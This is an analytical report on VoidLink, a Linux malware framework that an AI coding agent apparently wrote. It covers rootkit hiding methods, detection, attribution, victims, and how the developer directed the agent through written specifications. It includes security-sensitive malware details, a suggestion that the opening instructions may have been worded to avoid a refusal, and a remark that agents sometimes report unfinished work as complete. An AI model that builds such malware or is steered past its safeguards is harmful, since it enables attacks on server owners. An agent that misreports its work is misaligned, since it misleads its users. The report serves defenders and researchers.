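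Elastic considers comparing different views of the same system one of the most effective detection methods. An administrator can compare the output of netstat with that of ss, or the list of running processes with the kernel's directory of them. If VoidLink's eBPF program has failed to load, a hidden connection will be missing from netstat but still appear in ss. Small differences between process lists are often harmless, because programs start and stop between counts, but a difference that persists needs an explanation.

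This comparison can fail when the rootkit works as intended. If the kernel module and the eBPF program hide the same connection, neither netstat nor ss will show it. Some versions of the module also remove themselves from more than one of the system's lists of modules. Elastic therefore advises repeating some of these checks from a trusted system, for instance by starting the machine from a clean disk. Restarting clears the implant from memory, but the rootkit's files and the settings that reload it may remain. Records kept outside the server can also help. If the company's firewall logged a long connection that neither netstat nor ss showed at the time, something on the server was probably hiding it.

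## How sophisticated is VoidLink?

The companies that analysed VoidLink all praised it, but for different reasons. Some were impressed by how much it can do, others by how well its parts work together, and others thought it used a method that no earlier malware had used. A program can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, it may have dozens of functions but crash constantly. The difference matters because Check Point presents VoidLink as evidence that AI can now produce sophisticated malware. An AI agent that combined many known functions into a working whole would be a smaller change than one that helped to invent a new kind of attack.

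### Compared with what?

Check Point Research called VoidLink "far more advanced than typical Linux malware" in its first report, mainly because of its many features and modular design. A week later, the firm also praised the malware's maturity and efficient architecture.

Typical Linux malware is a low standard for comparison, however. Kálnai and Hořejší (2016), in *DDoS Trojan*, surveyed the main families of malware that use infected Linux machines to overwhelm websites with traffic. Many of these machines have no regular user whose passwords or bank details are worth stealing, so attackers use their computing power and network connections instead. One family, MrBlack, did little more than flood its targets. Another, Setag, replaced the administrator's tools for listing processes and connections with copies of itself, but the copies didn't yet change what the administrator saw. The survey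 is a decade old, but most of the samples Rath found in late 2025 were still compiled copies of open-source malware.

Cisco Talos considers VoidLink "a giant leap" in the development of professional frameworks such as Cobalt Strike, but it is behind them in operating system support. Most of the frameworks Talos sees support Windows, macOS and Linux, while the only VoidLink implants that researchers have obtained run on Linux.

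A name in the code supports Check Point's view that VoidLink borrowed its plugin design from Cobalt Strike. Sysdig found that VoidLink's plugin interface is labeled "BeaconAPI", and Beacon is the name of Cobalt Strike's implant. Ontinue also saw a resemblance to Cobalt Strike in how VoidLink communicates with its server.

These comparisons all concern features and design. None of the companies reports testing VoidLink and Cobalt Strike against the same security products, so their praise doesn't show which is better at avoiding detection.

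### How much of the long feature list is real?

VoidLink has a wide range of functions, though fewer than it has plugins. Check Point Research describes 35 plugins, but leaving out the near-duplicates, the empty test and the broken exploit gives 29 distinct functions, which is still a lot for one framework.

Most of these functions are familiar. Cisco Talos calls the plugins "standard", and Check Point says the plugin for escaping from Docker containers tries known techniques.

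The cloud functions are also narrower than some descriptions suggest. Ontinue names actual keys only for Amazon, although it writes that VoidLink targets the credentials of every major cloud provider. For Google, it lists only a project name and a region, which are not secret, and for Alibaba and Tencent it describes only how the implant recognises the provider. One plugin searches a program's settings for secrets of any kind, so an operator could still find keys for the other providers.

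The implant's failure to request Amazon's temporary role credentials is another surprising gap in malware designed for the cloud.

### "Defense contractor grade"

Cisco Talos gives the most flattering description of VoidLink, calling it "defense contractor grade" because it logs every action and has three levels of user account.

These features are better evidence of the developer's intended customers than of technical skill. Activity logs and permission levels are common in business software, and a web developer with no knowledge of malware could add them. They are also of little use without a working login, and for a short time anyone could open VoidLink's control panel without logging in.

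Talos also calls VoidLink a "near-production-ready proof of concept", which sounds much less impressive. Both descriptions can be right if the earlier one refers to the design and this one to how much of it the developer had finished. Talos bases this one on the development timeline that Check Point reported.

Ontinue disagrees, arguing that VoidLink is a fully functional implant with a real C2 server and "not a proof of concept". Talos's own report of victims supports Ontinue. However, attackers can use malware long before it is finished, so the report doesn't show that VoidLink was complete.

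### Was any of it new?

Sysdig makes the strongest claim of novelty, describing VoidLink as the first documented malware whose C2 server builds a kernel module for each victim and calling the design "never-before-seen". It compares VoidLink with four earlier tools, Krasue, Diamorphine, Drovorub and BPFDoor. Drovorub has a single prebuilt module, and BPFDoor can do only what eBPF allows.

The comparison leaves out XorDDoS, a trojan that researchers discovered in September 2014. Kálnai and Hořejší describe how it obtained its rootkit. After the attackers guessed a server's password, an installation script sent their own server a code derived from the victim's kernel version. If the attackers' server recognised the code, it returned a copy of the trojan with a matching rootkit. Otherwise, the script uploaded the victim's kernel headers, which describe the kernel's internal structures and are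 needed to build a module. The attackers' server could then supply a new copy with a rootkit that fitted.

Sysdig's claim to a first is wrong, because the security company FireEye reported much the same more than ten years earlier, in 2015. According to TechCentral.ie, FireEye found that the attackers' servers used this information to build a customised rootkit automatically for each infected system. SecurityWeek's report on the same research describes malware "compiled on-demand on sophisticated build systems".

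VoidLink changed the method so that its server can also send an eBPF program. The request that Sysdig published indicates whether the victim has kernel headers but doesn't include them, so less data leaves the machine.

The server needs the right kernel headers to build a module, and it may not have them if a company has modified its own kernel. XorDDoS could take the headers from the victim instead. Sysdig's claim that VoidLink's method supports "unlimited kernels" may therefore be too broad.

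Elastic Security Labs offers better evidence of originality in the details of the rootkit. Besides the rare pairing of a kernel module with an eBPF program, Elastic points to the way VoidLink hides connections from ss, which it calls creative and "rarely documented", and the module's three-second delay, which it considers uncommon. The rootkit also uses older techniques. Its earliest version intercepts requests to the kernel with a method Linux rootkits have used for many years, and later versions find the kernel's functions with a trick that Diamorphine helped popularise.

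Even VoidLink's less common methods were not unique to it for long, if they ever were. In *Detection primitives for eBPF rootkits*, Susini and Muir (2026) list VoidLink and LinkPro, the backdoor that Synacktiv analysed, as examples of a trend over the past couple of years. They write that recent eBPF rootkits evade both ss and bpftool, which administrators use to list eBPF programs. VoidLink seems less sophisticated than the best of them, because Elastic says bpftool can still reveal its eBPF program.

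Elastic's analysis suggests that Rath slightly understated how new VoidLink's techniques were when saying that none was new, but the analysis doesn't identify any technique as the first of its kind.

### How well is VoidLink built?

The evidence that VoidLink is well engineered comes partly from how it handles failures. Sysdig notes that it has fallback methods for installing its rootkit and several ways of controlling the rootkit, and infers that the developers had experience of real operations.

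Elastic Security Labs found similar care in the rootkit's code. When a compiler optimises the kernel, it sometimes changes the names of functions that a rootkit needs to find. VoidLink's version for older kernels systematically checks for the altered names, which Elastic takes as a sign that the developers had run into this problem in practice. VoidLink also checks for the operator's hidden pings at two points where the kernel handles network traffic, while most rootkits use only one, so a server's firewall settings are less likely to block a command.

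The published analyses also contain a long list of faults.

| Fault | Reported by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A plugin for gaining administrator rights doesn't work | Check Point Research | The operator needs another tool |
| Mesh networking was unfinished in January | Check Point Research | Servers without internet access are harder to control |
| The implant doesn't request Amazon's role credentials | Ontinue | It misses keys that many cloud servers use |
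| The delays between check-ins contradict their labels | Sysdig | The implant may be less cautious on monitored servers |
| Hidden pings have weak encryption | Elastic Security Labs | Defenders can read any commands they capture |
| Two control channels use opposite numbers for hiding processes and ports | Sysdig | A mix-up would hide the wrong thing |
| Many builds contain debug symbols | Check Point Research | Analysts can understand the code more easily |
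| The implant contains detailed log messages, and its startup steps have the wrong numbers | Ontinue | The messages help analysts, but the wrong numbers do no harm |
| The C2 server identifies itself as VoidLink | Cybersecurity Today | Researchers can recognise it |

The broken plugin is only one of 37, but it matters because VoidLink needs administrator rights to install its kernel rootkits, and this is the only plugin on Check Point's list for gaining them on an ordinary server. An intruder who breaks into the online shop's server through its website, which runs with limited rights, can run VoidLink there. But VoidLink can't hide anything in the kernel until the intruder gains administrator rights some other way.

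The hidden pings show VoidLink's uneven quality. Ontinue found that the implant encrypts its ordinary traffic with AES-256, a strong modern cipher. The commands in pings use a key of only one byte, so a defender who records a command can quickly try all 256 possible keys. Elastic Security Labs notes that this still keeps casual monitoring tools from reading the commands.

A worse weakness is that the command that gives a program full administrator rights doesn't check who sent it. Another intruder with access to the same server could use it if they knew or guessed the marker and the key.

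One of the rootkit's defences against analysts also seems incomplete. Every five seconds, the kernel module checks whether any of about a dozen debugging and monitoring tools are running. If it finds one, the version for older kernels can temporarily stop hiding or destroy itself. In the code that Elastic published from the newest version, the module only records the detection.

The debug symbols are weaker evidence of poor work than they may seem. Rath told Cybersecurity Today that every build had them, but Check Point wrote in its report that "many" did, and Sysdig noted intact symbols in only one of the five files it examined. Kálnai and Hořejší often found debug symbols in Linux malware a decade earlier, so VoidLink's developer was not unusual in leaving them in.

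Some of the faults are probably there because the samples were unfinished. Check Point thought they were builds in progress, and developers often leave symbols, test plugins and log messages in place until a product is ready. This is a weaker explanation for the unprotected administrator command, which is part of the design of a rootkit that had already gone through several generations.

The best reason to call VoidLink sophisticated is its breadth. It has an unusual number of functions for Linux malware, even excluding the duplicates and those that fail. Its overall design is good, and its engineering, though careless in places, is much better than that of the Linux malware researchers usually find. Little evidence supports calling it technically novel, beyond a few details of its rootkit. Sysdig, despite its mistaken claim about server-built modules, reached much the same view. It considered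 the individual techniques well documented but was impressed by how the developers had combined them.

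## Who is behind VoidLink, and has it been used against real victims?

Check Point Research named no author or victim in its report of 13 January 2026 and did not determine VoidLink's purpose. A week later, the company wrote that command-and-control (C2) infrastructure had appeared around the malware, which suggested somebody was preparing to use it.

On 10 February, Cisco Talos reported that a group it calls UAT-9921 had used VoidLink against several organisations from September 2025 into January 2026. No other company has published evidence of named or counted victims, so the case for real attacks depends heavily on how reliable this report is.

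### The group that Talos calls UAT-9921

UAT-9921 is a tracking label for a set of intrusions that Talos attributes to the same people. The label doesn't identify them. Talos has medium confidence that the group has been active since at least 2019, which in threat reports generally means that the evidence fits but has gaps. Talos considers VoidLink a recent addition to the group's tools.

Talos has high confidence that the group gets in with credentials it already holds or by exploiting flaws in how Java programs unpack data from other machines, notably in Apache Dubbo, which connects the parts of large Java applications. There are also signs that the group may sometimes use malicious documents to get in, but Talos obtained no samples of them.

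Once inside, the group installs VoidLink's implant to hide its presence. It also turns some hijacked servers into C2 servers, so the machine that sends commands to an implant may belong to another victim. The group runs Fscan, an open-source scanner, through a relay on an infected server to look for more machines on the internal network, and it also scans outside the victim's network. Talos saw no sign that the group used AI tools during these intrusions, although it accepts that AI helped to build VoidLink.

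Most of the victims were technology companies, and some were in financial services. Talos doubts that the group was targeting particular organisations, because the group scanned whole blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses and VoidLink works on many kinds of cloud server. Talos names no victim, gives no total and doesn't say whether the intruders stole anything. It refers to "VoidLink-related victims", which may not mean that every victim had the implant on its servers.

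The dates are the most disputed part. Pedro Drimel of Check Point told The Hacker News (2026) that his team had seen no evidence of VoidLink in use in September 2025, or of the group's activity since 2019. He added that Check Point could not verify activity outside its own data and sources. His reply does not rule out the dates, because security companies learn of intrusions largely through their own customers and sensors. Cisco could easily have seen attacks that Check Point missed, but nobody has confirmed the September cases.

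Talos thinks the September victims had version 1.0 of VoidLink and that Check Point's planning documents date from version 2.0. If so, the week in late November produced a new version of existing malware. Talos doesn't explain how it recognised the earlier version. The January activity is easier to accept, because by then several companies had copies of VoidLink and knew what to look for.

### Could the attacks have been authorised tests?

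Talos raises the possibility that the intrusions were red-team exercises, in which an organisation pays specialists to attack it as real intruders would. Usually only a few managers know, so that the testers can see how other staff respond. If the online shop had hired a red team, its administrators might have found VoidLink on a server and reported a break-in without knowing that their employer had ordered it.

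The caveat is based on VoidLink's activity logs and view-only accounts, which would suit a testing company. How the group got in doesn't settle the matter, because red teams also exploit real flaws, and clients sometimes give them a working login to save time. A testing company with several clients could also account for victims in two industries over five months.

The scanning is harder to explain as a test. A client can authorise attacks only on its own systems, and a scan of 256 neighbouring internet addresses will often reach someone else's machines. A careful red team would also have little reason to run its C2 server on a client's machine when it could rent a server. Neither point is conclusive, since a large company may own a whole block of addresses and some testers are careless. On balance, the behaviour Talos describes looks more like unauthorised intrusion. A victim could settle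 much of this by saying whether it had hired testers, but none seems to have spoken publicly.

A post published soon afterward on Cisco's company blog omits the caveat. It refers to "real campaigns" by an advanced threat actor and doesn't mention red teams. The post promotes Hypershield, a Cisco security product, and adds no evidence for the stronger claim.

### What Elastic's data dump adds

In March, Elastic Security Labs published an analysis of a data dump containing source code, compiled modules and scripts for VoidLink's rootkit. Elastic found the files during another investigation and doesn't say where. It attributed them to the same Chinese-speaking actor because the comments were in simplified Chinese and the scripts pointed to servers at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider.

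Better evidence that the files are genuine comes from a comment Elastic found in the dump, which explains why the developers moved one hiding method to eBPF. The same comment appears in the malware that Sysdig had examined two months earlier. The dump therefore contains VoidLink's code, but it doesn't show who had been keeping the copy.

Elastic concluded that the developers had used the rootkit against real targets. Most of its evidence fits testing about as well.

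| What the dump contains | How it fits use on victims | How it fits testing |
|---|---|---|
| Modules compiled for specific kernels | An intruder needs a module that matches the victim's kernel | A developer needs one that matches each test machine |
| A version for CentOS 7, an old Linux distribution | Companies still run old servers, and an intruder has to cope with them | The developer may have been preparing for such servers |
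| A script that reloads the rootkit when the machine starts and hides any implant running from memory | An intruder wants to keep access after a reboot | The developer has to check that the rootkit survives one |
| A tool that can find a rootkit again after an earlier operator changed its secret marker | Several operators may share infected machines | The developer may have added the function before anyone needed it |
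| Two Alibaba Cloud addresses in the operator's scripts | They may belong to victims | They may belong to the developer |

The startup script loads the rootkit from a folder in the administrator's home directory that has the same name as one of the development folders in the dump. This suggests testing, because a developer trying out new code would naturally leave it in its working folder, while an intruder would have good reason to choose a less revealing name. Elastic instead reads the fixed location as a sign of active deployment.

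Only the two addresses might identify a victim. They appear in usage examples for a tool that sends commands to infected machines, in the place where the operator would enter the target. Elastic's text accordingly describes "operational use on actual targets". But its closing list of technical indicators labels both addresses "Operator IP", which would make them the attacker's own.

One of Elastic's two addresses seems to be the attacker's. It is identical to the C2 server address that Sysdig had decoded from VoidLink's first loader. Check Point probably found the source code and planning documents on this same server, since Rath told Cybersecurity Today that the leak came from the C2 server named in the malware. People usually keep unfinished work on a machine they control, so the simplest explanation is that the developer rented this server and tried the rootkit on it.

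If the group runs C2 servers on hijacked machines and hides them with VoidLink, as Talos's account suggests, the same address could belong to both a victim and an operator. Nothing published about the second address shows whose it was. Elastic's dump is good evidence that somebody tested the rootkit on working systems and prepared it for long-term use, but it adds little evidence that anyone was attacked.

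### Did the developer carry out the intrusions?

Check Point thinks one person made VoidLink, and Talos describes a group that uses it. The developer could belong to that group, work for it or have sold it the malware.

Talos found that the operators had source code for some of the kernel modules and tools that could control implants without the C2 server. It inferred that they had inside knowledge of how the implants communicate. Malware buyers often receive only finished programs, so this suggests the operators have a close connection to the developer.

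The inference is weaker than it looks because some of these things are included in VoidLink itself. The larger version of the implant that Sysdig examined contains the rootkit's source code, and Sysdig found a complete script for sending commands by ping embedded in the malware. Anyone with the right files could have extracted both. Talos may have seen other code and better tools, but it doesn't describe what it saw in enough detail to tell.

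A group could also have obtained VoidLink from the developer's open directory, where any visitor around the end of 2025 could have taken the source code. That could explain how an unconnected group had it in January, but not an attack the previous September. If Talos has the dates right, the group it describes got VoidLink from the developer or from somebody close to the developer.

Talos says that development seems to have been split into teams, but that it is unclear how separate those teams were from the operators. Check Point had by then concluded that the three teams in the planning documents were roles for an AI agent. Talos cites those documents but doesn't address this conclusion, so its mention of teams is weak evidence that several people wrote the malware.

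### What the Chinese language shows

Nobody has publicly named VoidLink's developer. The planning documents, the control panel and the comments in the code are all in Chinese. The developer used a ByteDance programming environment and, it seems, Alibaba servers. Rath told Cybersecurity Today that the developer worked on a MacBook.

The developer probably reads and writes Chinese. Sysdig noted that the Chinese comments in the kernel module were technically precise and did not read like machine translation. This is weaker evidence now that AI models can write fluent technical Chinese. The developer's instructions to the AI agent are better evidence, because they were also in Chinese and the developer exposed them by mistake. Someone could have planted them to frame a Chinese speaker, but that would have taken a lot of work on files that researchers might never have found.

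Linking VoidLink to a government takes more than signs that its developer speaks Chinese. More than a billion people speak Chinese, among them criminals, security consultants and hobbyists, and many live outside China. Alibaba also rents servers to foreign customers. Analysts usually link a group to a state through evidence such as servers it shares with a known state group, victims that match a government's interests, or records of who employs its members. None of the published work on VoidLink contains such evidence. The malware's quality, which first led Check Point to consider a state link, is also weak evidence, since one capable person with an AI agent could apparently produce it.

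Some wording in these reports makes the link to China sound firmer than it is. Check Point Research attributed VoidLink to "Chinese-affiliated" developers, which could suggest they work for a Chinese organisation. But it also described the control panel as localised for "Chinese-affiliated operators", and a translated menu can show only which language its users read. Talos was more careful and said only that the group knows Chinese.

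The choice of targets doesn't point clearly to a government either. Indiscriminate scanning of technology and financial companies would suit a thief at least as well as a spy. Some victims may be in China. VoidLink recognises Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds, and Sysdig found that it checks for Aegis, an Alibaba security product. Dubbo, the software that the group exploits, also began at Alibaba and is popular with Chinese companies. This is weak evidence, since a developer in China might add the cloud and Aegis checks to test on local servers, but it makes it unsafe to assume that VoidLink's operators are Chinese hackers attacking foreign companies.

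### Since February 2026

Later descriptions of UAT-9921 have become more definite without new evidence. Malpedia, a malware encyclopedia hosted by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, calls the group "China-nexus" in its entry *UAT-9921*. The security industry uses that label for groups linked to China, and often for those that serve its government. The entry also lists critical infrastructure as a target. Talos had written only that critical infrastructure relies heavily on Linux, and had reported no victims there.

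Malpedia lists two February reports on the group, one from Talos and the other from Isovalent, which Cisco owns. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have since reported an arrest, named a person or organisation behind VoidLink, or published another sighting of it in an attack. This lack of news is hard to interpret. The developer may have given up after the leak, or may have changed VoidLink enough that researchers no longer recognise it. The rootkit may also still be running on servers whose owners haven't checked for it.

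## How did the developer use the AI agent?

According to the leaked files, VoidLink's developer gave the agent a rough design and some existing code, and had it write a plan before writing any of the malware. The agent then carried out the plan in short stages and tested each one. Programmers call this way of working spec-driven development.

Check Point Research recovered the planning documents and the code, but only a summary of the developer's opening instructions and not the full conversation with the agent. There is therefore better evidence of how the project started and what it produced than of the exchanges in between.

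### How spec-driven development works

In spec-driven development, a programmer first writes detailed specifications, often with an AI model's help, and an agent then implements them task by task.

Suppose the online shop's programmer asks an agent to add discount codes. The agent has to guess whether a customer can combine two codes and whether a discount also applies to delivery. It may guess wrong, or guess one way in the checkout page and another way in the database code. With spec-driven development, the programmer settles these points in a written specification, which the agent turns into a plan and a list of tasks. The programmer can then correct a mistake in the plan in seconds, before any code exists, instead of fixing it later in what may be a dozen files.

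The specification also contains acceptance criteria, the conditions a feature must meet to count as finished. One criterion might be that an expired discount code leaves the price unchanged. The agent can turn this into a test and keep correcting the code until the code passes. Without such a test, the agent has to judge whether the feature works, and agents sometimes report unfinished work as complete.

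Written specifications also help because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In a long session, an agent may lose track of early decisions, but it can reread the specifications in the project folder before each task.

Check Point Research considers this disciplined method, combined with knowledge of security, the main difference between VoidLink's developer and people on criminal forums who simply ask a model for malware. But the developer may not have needed much self-discipline. TRAE advertises that its website-building agent starts by drafting a requirements document, so the software may have encouraged users to plan first.

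### The seed design and the request for a plan

The earliest evidence of the developer's method is a Chinese-language instruction document that TRAE generated automatically. It summarises the first exchange with the agent as a list of key points.

One point refers to a text file whose name means "C2 architecture". The developer wanted the agent to read this file, divide the design into components and work out what a complete framework would need. In the last point, the agent replies that it will begin once it has the file, so the document covers only the start of the project.

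Check Point infers from a mention of existing code that the developer gave the agent a small codebase to start from, and that new code later replaced all of it.

The developer asked the agent for a summary of the architecture and a technical roadmap, and told it not to write code yet. Check Point could not tell whether the developer worded the opening instructions purely for efficiency or also to avoid a refusal.

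The biggest unknown in this reconstruction is what the architecture file contained. Check Point seems never to have seen the file, because it describes only what the file "likely contained". The agent did most of the design if the file held a page of loose ideas, but mainly filled in the details if an experienced malware author had written a detailed document. How much the agent did also depends on the starting code, which may have been a bare skeleton, as Check Point believes, but could also have come from an open-source project or from the earlier version of VoidLink that Talos thinks existed.

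### A plan for three invented teams

The agent produced a work plan for three development teams, in which Core would write in Zig, Arsenal in C and Backend in Go. In the finished malware, the implant is in Zig and the kernel module is in C, so Core was probably meant to build the implant and Arsenal the rootkits and other attack tools. Backend was presumably meant to build the C2 server.

The three teams didn't exist, and the agent did all of their work. Check Point writes that the developer asked for a plan with several teams, but the opening instructions it describes don't mention teams. The agent may have added them itself, since language models learn from many software plans written at companies with several teams.

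The division was still useful. It separated VoidLink's parts by programming language, so the agent could work on the implant without reading the server's code. It also meant the documents had to define how the parts would communicate.

The planning documents filled 11 folders. The table lists their contents as Check Point describes them, and the uses in the last column are inferred from those descriptions.

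| Folder | Contents | Probable use |
|---|---|---|
| Development plans | Sprint schedules, task lists and progress tracking | Deciding what to build next |
| Design documents | Architecture, modules and protocols | Fitting a new part into the whole |
| Standards | Coding rules and definitions of interfaces | Keeping the code consistent |
| Protocols | Message formats and a register of command numbers | Keeping the implant and C2 server compatible |
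| Technical solutions | Ways to implement particular features | Choosing a method before writing code |
| Technical research | eBPF research, network analysis and designs for experiments | Investigating features that might not work |
| Analysis reports | Assessments of the architecture and comparisons of functions | Finding gaps in the design |
| Progress reports | Weekly and milestone updates | Resuming work after a break |
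| Problem analysis | Bug reports and summaries of fixes | Avoiding the same mistake twice |
| Test reports | Test and validation results | Confirming that a feature was finished |
| Deployment guides | Instructions for a quick start and for live use | Helping the operator install the framework |

Some of these documents seem to have come directly from the developer's request for a plan. The bug analyses and test results must have come later, once there was something to test, so the documentation grew during the work. The schedule also grew, from 20 weeks in the earliest plan to more than 30 in the full set of documents. The earliest plan also refers to separate files for each sprint, which would have let the agent read the instructions for one sprint without the rest.

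Parts of VoidLink are inconsistent despite the documents. Two of the channels for controlling the rootkit swap the command numbers for hiding processes and hiding ports, a mistake that a register of command numbers should prevent. Sysdig inferred that the code for the two channels had developed independently. Either the register didn't cover both channels or the agent didn't follow it.

### Building and testing one sprint at a time

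The agent then implemented the plan sprint by sprint. It had coding standards to follow, which covered details as small as the header of each source file. An experienced programmer working alone may not need such rules because their habits are settled, but an agent without them can easily name or arrange the same thing differently from one session to the next.

Each sprint had a list of features with acceptance criteria, and the agent wrote code and tests for them. At the end of a sprint, the developer could save the working version in Git as a point to return to, test the malware by hand, refine the specifications and plan the next sprint.

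Check Point compares the developer to a product owner, who decides what a software team should build and whether the result is good enough, but usually doesn't write the code.

Part of this account comes from Check Point's re-creation of the workflow, in which its researchers gave the leaked specifications to an agent. The leaked files confirm that VoidLink's developer had sprint plans, coding standards and test reports. The files are weaker evidence of what the developer did between sprints, such as how carefully they checked the agent's work or whether they saved a version each time.

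The tests missed some errors. Running the Mac-only privilege plugin once on a Linux server would have exposed the mistake. The contradictory delays between check-ins are harder to catch. A test might confirm that the implant changes its timing when it finds a security product, but miss that one of the delays changes in the wrong direction.

### About ten attempts at one component

The work was probably less orderly than the sprint plans suggest. The rootkit files that Elastic Security Labs analysed show repeated attempts at individual components. Elastic found about ten versions of the eBPF program that hides connections from ss, a matching series of programs to load them, and six versions of a program that hides processes.

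Several of the versions that hide connections contain comments about different approaches, including some the developer had tried and abandoned. Elastic thinks a language model wrote these comments while reasoning about what to try next.

The rootkit for CentOS 7 contains a longer history. A list at the top of the file divides the changes into five phases:

1. Correcting security and logic errors
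2. Making the rootkit harder to detect
3. Supporting more kernel versions
4. Improving stability
5. Adding defences against analysts

Individual changes in the code have matching numbers, so the third fix in the second phase is 2.3. Elastic compares the phases to turns in a conversation, in which the developer asked for one kind of improvement at a time and the model made and numbered the changes. This is plausible, but Elastic hadn't seen the conversation either, and a careful human programmer might keep a similar list.

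Elastic concludes that the developer most likely set the requirements, tested the rootkit on real systems and reported errors, while the model wrote the first versions and fixed them. The files include modules compiled for specific kernels, which supports the claim about testing.

A specification helps less with the rootkits. It can state that the ss command must not show a certain connection, but it can't establish in advance which method will hide it without making the kernel unstable. Somebody has to load the rootkit on a Linux machine to test it. An agent with access to a test machine could do some of this itself, but Elastic's files don't show whether VoidLink's agent had that access.

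The developer kept each attempt as a separate numbered file and so could go back to an earlier one, much as with the versions saved after each sprint. Elastic doesn't date the files, and it is unclear where they fit in the sprint schedule.

### What the developer and the agent each contributed

The table combines Check Point's and Elastic's accounts of who did what.

| Part of the work | Developer | Agent |
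|---|---|---|
| Design | Set the goal, supplied the seed design and starting code | Divided the design into components and expanded it |
| Specifications | Asked for them and refined them | Wrote most of the text |
| Code | Wrote little of the final version | Wrote nearly all of it |
| Testing | Tried the rootkit on real systems | Wrote tests for each feature |
| Integration | Combined the parts into a working system | Implemented the interfaces between them |
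| Corrections | Reported errors and asked for improvements | Repaired the code |

The evidence is strongest for the specifications and the code, which were both in the leak, and weaker for the design. Rath argued on Cybersecurity Today that the developer must have known which features to ask for, and his colleague Pedro Drimel pointed to the project's specific requirements for checking each stage. But a model can also suggest features and tests, and without the architecture file it is hard to tell which ideas were the developer's.

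Sysdig examined the malware and the rootkit source code inside it, but not the planning documents, and credited AI only with routine material such as debug messages and response templates. Elastic's files suggest the model also wrote and repaired much of the kernel code, the most specialised part of VoidLink.

The companies also differ on how closely the developer supervised the agent. Check Point Research says the developer directed, reviewed and refined the work. Ontinue infers "minimal human review" from the numbered phase labels and detailed log messages in the implant, though unfinished software often contains such messages. Both companies could be right if the developer mostly tested what the malware did and read little of the code. That would also explain why VoidLink has so many working functions but still contains mistakes that a careful reader would notice.

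Rath blamed the agent for leaving debug symbols in the builds and making the C2 server identify itself by name, both things that developers of ordinary software might do.

### Which model did the agent use?

None of the companies that analysed VoidLink has named the language model behind the agent. TRAE, the software around the model, offers models from several companies. Rath told Cybersecurity Today that Check Point didn't know which model the developer had chosen. He doubted that the model ran on the developer's own MacBook, because the best coding models need far more computing power.

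Anthropic's Claude models are less likely candidates than the others. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025) reports that TRAE stopped offering them in early November 2025. That was about three weeks before the date of the earliest planning document. Anthropic had restricted access for Chinese-owned companies, and TRAE said it would rely on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The developer may have used one of these or one of ByteDance's own models, and the published files don't rule out a second tool.

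The choice of model may have mattered less than the specifications. In its re-creation, Check Point found that the model still affected the code's quality and style, but that detailed documents left the model less room for interpretation. Rath (2026) goes further in *Spec-driven malware*, the abstract of a talk for October's Virus Bulletin conference, arguing that the specifications now contain the idea of a piece of malware, while its code and even its programming language become interchangeable.

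His example is a Rust successor to VoidLink that Check Point discovered. It suggests that somebody continued the work after the leak, though it's unclear from the abstract who did, or whether they used the original specifications. An agent can also translate source code into another language, so a copy of the code from the open directory would have been enough.

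## How strong is the evidence that AI wrote VoidLink?

An AI agent very likely wrote most of VoidLink's code, but it is far less clear how much of the design was the agent's. Nobody outside the project has seen a record of an agent writing the code. Check Point inferred that one did, mainly from files on the developer's open server, and other companies drew similar conclusions from features of the malware's code. The files are much better evidence because they connect an agent to this project, while most of these features could also come from a tidy human programmer.

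### The files that TRAE generated

The most direct evidence of AI's involvement is the instruction document that Check Point Research found beside VoidLink's source code, in which TRAE automatically summarised the developer's opening request. This evidence doesn't depend on judging whether text looks AI-written, and the file wouldn't exist if the developer had never used TRAE's agent on VoidLink. But it covers only the first exchange, in which the developer asked for a plan and told the agent not to write code yet. On its own, the file doesn't rule out that the developer had the agent draft the plan and then wrote the malware by hand.

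The planning documents make that less likely. Check Point thinks a language model wrote them too, because they are highly structured, uniform in format and unusually detailed. They include weekly progress reports and summaries of bug fixes. Few people working alone would write these, so an agent was probably still working on the project once there was code to test.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Check Point published a translated outline of the instruction document and pictures of some other files, but Sysdig, Ontinue and Elastic don't report having copies of the TRAE files. Check Point's commercial interest in the story is another reason for caution. But inventing the files would have been risky, because anyone who had visited the open server could have contradicted Check Point. The company also had to revise what it had published a week earlier to fit the new account.

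### The match between the rules and the code

Check Point Research compared the leaked coding standards with the recovered source code and found that they matched so closely that there was "little room for doubt" that the code followed those exact instructions. Its article illustrates this with one pair of pictures, a header from the standards beside a header from the code. Check Point doesn't say how many files it compared or how many departures from the standards it found.

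The TRAE files show only that an agent planned VoidLink. The match shows that the code followed the plan, though a disciplined human team could have followed it too. Neat code is no proof of AI either, because Go and Zig both come with tools that format code automatically. But those tools don't write file headers in a prescribed style, and a developer working alone has little reason to follow a long rulebook in every file. An agent can follow it consistently with almost no effort from the developer.

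The rules could also have come from the code. Programmers who start using an agent on an older project sometimes have it read the existing code and write down the conventions, and the rules and the code would then match just as closely. Check Point's dates count against this, since the earliest plan already included the rules. But the agent did receive some starting code and may have taken a few conventions from it.

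### Check Point's attempt to rebuild VoidLink

Check Point also tested what an agent would do with the leaked documents. Its researchers already had the design, so they used the regular version of TRAE instead of the paid SOLO mode. They told the agent to implement the framework one sprint at a time, follow the coding standards and feature lists, and write tests for the acceptance criteria. The agent gradually produced code that resembled VoidLink's "in structure and content".

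The experiment suggests that the documents were detailed enough for an agent to use as working instructions. This answers the reasonable concern that they were too vague to build anything from, or were written mainly to impress a customer.

Check Point's experiment is weaker evidence of how the original developer worked. Check Point skipped the design stage, so it didn't test whether an agent could have produced the plan from the developer's rough notes. The article shows the project's files after the second sprint, but doesn't report how many sprints the researchers completed, which model they used or whether the result worked as malware.

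The experiment also lacked a comparison with human-written code. A human programmer would probably have produced something like VoidLink from the same documents, because the documents specified the architecture, modules and interfaces. As published, the experiment shows that an agent can produce code like VoidLink's from these documents, but not that an agent wrote VoidLink. To show that, Check Point would have needed to find resemblances that didn't come from the specifications, such as the same odd names or the same mistakes.

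Check Point also did not measure how similar the two versions were. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) describes one way to do so. The study paired samples of real malware written in PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language, with plain-language descriptions. It then compared code that models generated from the descriptions with the originals, in both text and behaviour. The generated code often differed from the original in its text but still behaved as intended. Because two programs can do the same job without looking alike, a close match in the text would be worth reporting. Check Point's agent had much more detailed instructions than a short description, so its code should have come closer to the original than most of the generated PowerShell code did.

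Cisco Talos instead points to how quickly VoidLink was developed. It thinks a small team would have found it hard to build the malware in about two months without an AI-enabled programming environment. That is plausible, but the argument depends on the dates being accurate.

### Marks in the code itself

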